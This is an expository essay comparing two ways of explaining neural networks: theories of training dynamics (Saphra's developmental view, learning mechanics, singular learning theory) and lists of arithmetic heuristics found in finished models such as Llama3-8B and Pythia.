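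One way around the problem may be to summarize the training data with a few statistics, as is possible for UMA, the model of children's arithmetic. UMA often answers 4/5 × 3/5 with 12/5 because most of the textbook problems it trained on that had equal denominators were additions or subtractions. That statistic is enough to explain the error without reading every problem. If a few such statistics determined a language model's heuristics, the account of its training would be short again. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists the search for these statistics among the field's open problems.

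Lillicrap and Kording are sceptical of a similar hope in neuroscience, that a few statistics could describe a brain. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The facts in a language model's training text, such as facts about balloons, are not interchangeable either, so a few statistics are unlikely to summarise all of that text, though they might summarise the part that matters for addition.

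Another objection is that someone can run a training recipe without understanding what it produces. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. A reader can follow SCADS from count-all to min because its rules refer to counts and numbers. A neural network's update rule refers only to weights and errors, so someone could run it a thousand times without discovering that the network uses heuristics.

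Biderman and colleagues want more research on training, but they reject recipes that work for unknown reasons, which they call "opaque success". They would measure progress by three abilities, each harder than the last: predicting a property of a network before its training ends, redirecting training that is going wrong, and designing training that produces a chosen property. Because someone could gain each ability by trial and error, Biderman and colleagues treat the three as signs of understanding, not proof. Lillicrap and Kording give a good reason to look for a short explanation in the training process, but the code alone does not provide one.

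### Misreading a finished network

The computer scientist Naomi Saphra argues for studying training for a different reason. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she criticises researchers who inspect only the finished network, because it can mislead them. Knowing how cuckoos evolved makes it clear that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest is being exploited, though Europeans once believed the bird was honoured to find it. Parts of a network could likewise be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or just side effects of training.

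Saphra describes a case where she and her colleagues could have made such a mistake. They had trained text classifiers with different random seeds, and the classifiers fell into clusters that handled new examples differently. The clusters might have been separate end points of training, or one might have been an earlier stage on the way to the other. Checkpoints showed that classifiers near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some others moved to a better cluster.

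In Quanta Magazine's interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra says that most researchers ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. The interview gives an example from image recognition, where some neurons respond strongly to only one kind of image, such as pictures of cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons look essential. Switching off a neuron in a finished network can also mislead researchers. If the model then becomes bad at French, the neuron may be responsible for French, or it may interact strongly with many other parts.

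Saphra's most detailed case concerns models that fill in missing words. Some of their attention heads link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Earlier researchers had found these heads in finished models and shown that removing them did more damage than removing other heads. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* reports that, among 25 finished models trained from different random seeds, those whose heads followed the grammar more closely were not significantly better at predicting words or at tests of grammar.

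The same team then followed the models through training. After about 20,000 steps, the grammatical heads formed abruptly and the prediction error dropped. Scores on the grammar tests jumped soon afterwards. Both changes came earlier when the researchers encouraged the heads to form, and the models remained poor at grammar when the heads were suppressed throughout training.

This is good evidence that studying a network's training can reveal a dependency that comparing finished networks misses. However, the team knew which heads to follow only because others had already found them in finished models. Saphra proposes studying training as a supplement to such work. She accepts that some simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a particular property, can be supported without studying training.

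Her warning does apply to the list of heuristics in Llama3-8B, which is based only on the finished network. The evidence is better for Pythia-6.9B, where heuristics were the main source of correct answers at every checkpoint that Nikankin and colleagues analysed. Researchers often cannot check a model at several points in training. According to Saphra, even companies that allow some access to a model's internals rarely share checkpoints, and access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

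### Coarse laws of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues describe the theory of training they expect. They call it learning mechanics, after the branch of physics that explains how forces move objects. They say it should start from a basic description of training, make quantitative predictions that experiments can test, and have clear limits on where it applies. They also say it should not try to describe everything, since a map at the full resolution of the world would be as large as the world and of little use.

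One existing law of this kind relates a model's prediction error to its size. If each tenfold increase in size halved the part of the error that larger models can remove, a developer could forecast the error of a model ten times larger without knowing anything about how it would add. Nobody can yet derive the rate of improvement from first principles across realistic settings. The total error can also fall smoothly while models make sudden gains in particular skills, as happened in a study that Biderman and colleagues cite.

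Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will become the physics of deep learning, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of features and circuits inside networks, its biology. They expect a theory of learning to be too low-level to explain what a feature means. But it could establish when interpretability's assumptions hold, such as the assumption that a few parts of a network carry out a given task. Interpretability researchers would supply phenomena for the theory to explain. This has already happened with modular addition, where theorists, including Kunin, derived dials that others had found by inspection. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of language models to take a long time, and hope that theories of smaller pieces will be useful sooner.

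Stein and Raidl (2026) are less optimistic. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, they argue that researchers can have the code, the data and every setting and still not understand how a network learns. They attribute this "learning opacity" to three properties that networks share with complex systems in nature.

The first property is sensitivity to starting conditions. Stein and Raidl illustrate it with a simple rule from population biology that repeatedly replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*). After ten steps, starting from 0.51 gives about 0.53, while starting from 0.52 gives about 0.996. For neural networks, they cite an experiment in which changing only the range of the random starting weights changed the error on new examples by up to 12 percentage points. In another, a network learned with one spread of starting weights but not with a different one.

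The second property is feedback. Each weight's update depends on all the current weights and affects how the others change at the next step. Stein and Raidl think this may be why researchers struggle to find useful equations for realistic networks. Researchers instead have to rely on experiments, which are often biased towards the results the researchers want to demonstrate.

The third property is sensitivity to context, meaning the training data and their order. In one experiment, changing a single training image too slightly for a person to see reversed a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be unavoidable, because removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn.

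Their examples show that the details of training are hard to foresee, but some regularities hold despite all three properties. Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for a linear network exactly, even though its weights also affect one another's learning. He and colleagues could likewise predict a network's overall mix of frequencies despite its random starting weights. Stein and Raidl suggest that describing networks at a coarser level might be promising. Their argument therefore suggests that no one is likely to derive every heuristic in a particular language model from its training recipe, but it is a much weaker case against finding the coarse laws that Simon and colleagues are looking for.

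### Tests of developmental interpretability

Developmental interpretability tries to connect the mechanisms inside a network with a mathematical theory of its training. It uses singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe models where many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. Barez and colleagues list developmental interpretability as one of six orientations in the field, separate from the "ambitious" attempt to work out complete mechanisms.

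The theory's central quantity is the local learning coefficient, *λ*. It is defined using the volume of weight settings near a trained network's own that give an error within a small amount *ε* of that network's error. As *ε* shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to *ε* raised to the power *λ*. Suppose a network has two weights, *u* and *v*. If its error is (*u* + *v*)², raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the error unchanged, and *λ* is 1/2. If the error is *u*² + *v*², both weights have to stay near zero to keep the error small, and *λ* is 1. A solution with a lower coefficient is simpler in the sense that the data constrain its weights less.

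If two solutions fit *n* training examples equally well, the theory puts the odds in favour of the simpler one at roughly *n* raised to the difference between their coefficients. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are about 100 to 1. These odds apply to an ideal Bayesian learner, which considers every possible weight setting and favours those that fit the data, whereas ordinary training follows a single path through the settings. Some evidence suggests that ordinary training also favours simpler solutions in a similar way, but this remains a hypothesis.

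In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the theory to influence which of two rules a small network learns for judging whether strings of brackets are valid. The nested rule accepts a string if its brackets pair up with each opening bracket before its closing one, as in (()). The equal-count rule accepts any string with as many opening brackets as closing ones. The training data left out strings such as ))((, where the rules disagree, so either rule would get every training example right.

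Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected the coefficients of the two solutions, and used these estimates to design additional examples. They then trained 100 networks on each version of the data and tested them on the omitted strings. A network that follows the nested rule should get all of these right, and one that follows the equal-count rule should get all of them wrong.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings | Rules learned |
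|---|---|---|
| Original | 31% | Mostly equal-count, sometimes nested |
| With extra strings that were almost nested | 0.4% | Equal-count in all 100 networks |
| With extra strings that had almost equal counts | 50% | Nested more often than before |

The almost-nested strings worked as intended by making the nested solution more complex. The almost-equal strings also moved the networks in the intended direction, but they did so by making the nested solution simpler. Wang and Murfet had expected them to make the equal-count solution more complex.

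Wang and Murfet also changed the training of a 3-million-parameter language model to study its induction circuit. This group of attention heads helps the model continue a repeated phrase, for example by predicting "cat" after "the" if "the cat" appeared earlier. When they gave no weight to the tokens most closely linked to this circuit, it hardly formed. When they gave those tokens four times the usual weight, it formed sooner, often with three induction heads where ordinary models had one or two.

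These experiments show that a theory of training can guide changes to a network's internal mechanisms, which a list of heuristics cannot do by itself. But Wang and Murfet needed trained networks that followed each of the two bracket rules before they could choose between them. They could use the theory to favour one known rule over another, but not to work out which rules were possible.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the approach on a larger model, Pythia-1B. By intervening on the model, they identified 26 of its 144 large components, which include its attention heads, as a circuit for completing brackets. At all 154 of the model's checkpoints, they then measured how steeply the error would rise if each component's weights were disturbed, a quantity closely related to *λ*. They compared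 the results with the effect of switching each component off.

When a component's steepness changed between checkpoints, the effect of switching it off tended to change too, with a typical correlation of 0.51. Replacing the component's own effect with the typical effect across the whole model gave almost the same correlation, 0.50, so steepness was mostly following a general trend. Another measure, based on slightly scaling a component's output up or down, followed that component's own effect much more closely, with a correlation of 0.97. This close match is less surprising, because scaling down an output is a mild form of switching the component off.

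The results also depended on the text. In the finished model, learning coefficients and switching-off effects correlated at 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, but only at 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit. They acknowledge that such measurements cannot show by themselves which computation has changed. At best, researchers could use them to decide when and where in a large model to look for a new mechanism.

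### What each explanation can answer

An account of training and a list of heuristics are good at answering different questions:

| Question | Account of training | List of heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| What would change if the data changed? | Can answer, so far mainly for small networks | Cannot answer alone |
| Which heuristics are likely to form? | Can predict the kind of component in some small networks | Shows only what formed in the networks examined |
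| What does this network do with this input? | Cannot answer without an exact rerun and an inspection of the result | Can answer in part |
| Does this network contain one rare, harmful rule? | Can suggest which data to check | Can include the rule only if someone searched for it on the right inputs |

Biderman and colleagues distinguish two versions of the question about changing the data. One is what would usually happen if researchers removed some examples, shuffled the rest and trained again. The other is how much those examples influenced one existing network. The answers can differ, partly because data used later in training influence a network more. A general theory of training is better suited to the first version, since the second depends on what happened in one particular run.

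In language models, as in small networks, a theory will probably predict kinds of heuristic more easily than it predicts individual neurons. Biderman and colleagues cite a study that found that high-level mechanisms were consistent across checkpoints and model sizes, while the specific neurons were less consistent.

Those individual details matter for explaining a single answer. To find out why Llama3-8B gives a particular answer to 226 − 68, a researcher can look up the heuristics that match the problem and switch off their neurons. Knowing only that such heuristics generally form, the researcher could not tell whether this network favors 158 over 148. A list would make this possible only if it also recorded how strong each heuristic is.

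Neither an account of training nor a list of heuristics is reliable for finding one rare, harmful rule. Suppose a model follows such a rule on one input in a million, and the rule adds 10 units of error each time. The model's average error would rise by only 0.00001, so researchers could not detect the rule from a law about average error. If they tested 100,000 random inputs, they would have about a 90% chance of never triggering it.

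The existing list of heuristics would probably miss the rule as well. Nikankin and colleagues selected neurons for their effect on ordinary arithmetic problems, so they would have missed a neuron that matters only for a rare input. They also left some of the selected neurons unclassified. Inspecting the training data might help if the rule came from obvious examples, but the experiment with the altered image shows that an influential change can be invisible.

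### Replacing the list, keeping it or using both

An account of training is better than a list of heuristics when researchers want to understand networks in general. A list of neurons has to be compiled again for each network, but, as Biderman and colleagues point out, an account of a training process applies to every network the process produces. A successful derivation can also make a separate list unnecessary. For example, the theory of modular addition predicts both the dials and which wrong answers will score highest.

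Researchers still only hope to replace lists of heuristics with an account of training for language models. They could test such an account by using the training text and the update rule to predict which arithmetic heuristics a new model will contain, and roughly how strong each will be, before they look inside it. No account has passed this test yet.

People responsible for a particular network have good reasons to keep the list of heuristics. They need to know what that network does now, and they often cannot afford to retrain it or obtain its checkpoints. They can test the list directly by switching off neurons, whereas an account of training could be right about most networks but wrong about theirs. However, a list can also mislead, for the reasons Saphra gives.

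The most successful research so far has combined lists of heuristics with accounts of training. Researchers found the dials, the grammatical attention heads and the induction circuit in trained networks before others explained or manipulated how they form. An account of training can also improve a list by giving researchers a reason to expect a heuristic before they see it. Suppose a model's training text contained an unusual number of prices ending in 99. A theory might predict neurons that favour such answers. Finding them would support the theory, and would be better evidence that the category is real than a label chosen after inspecting the neurons.
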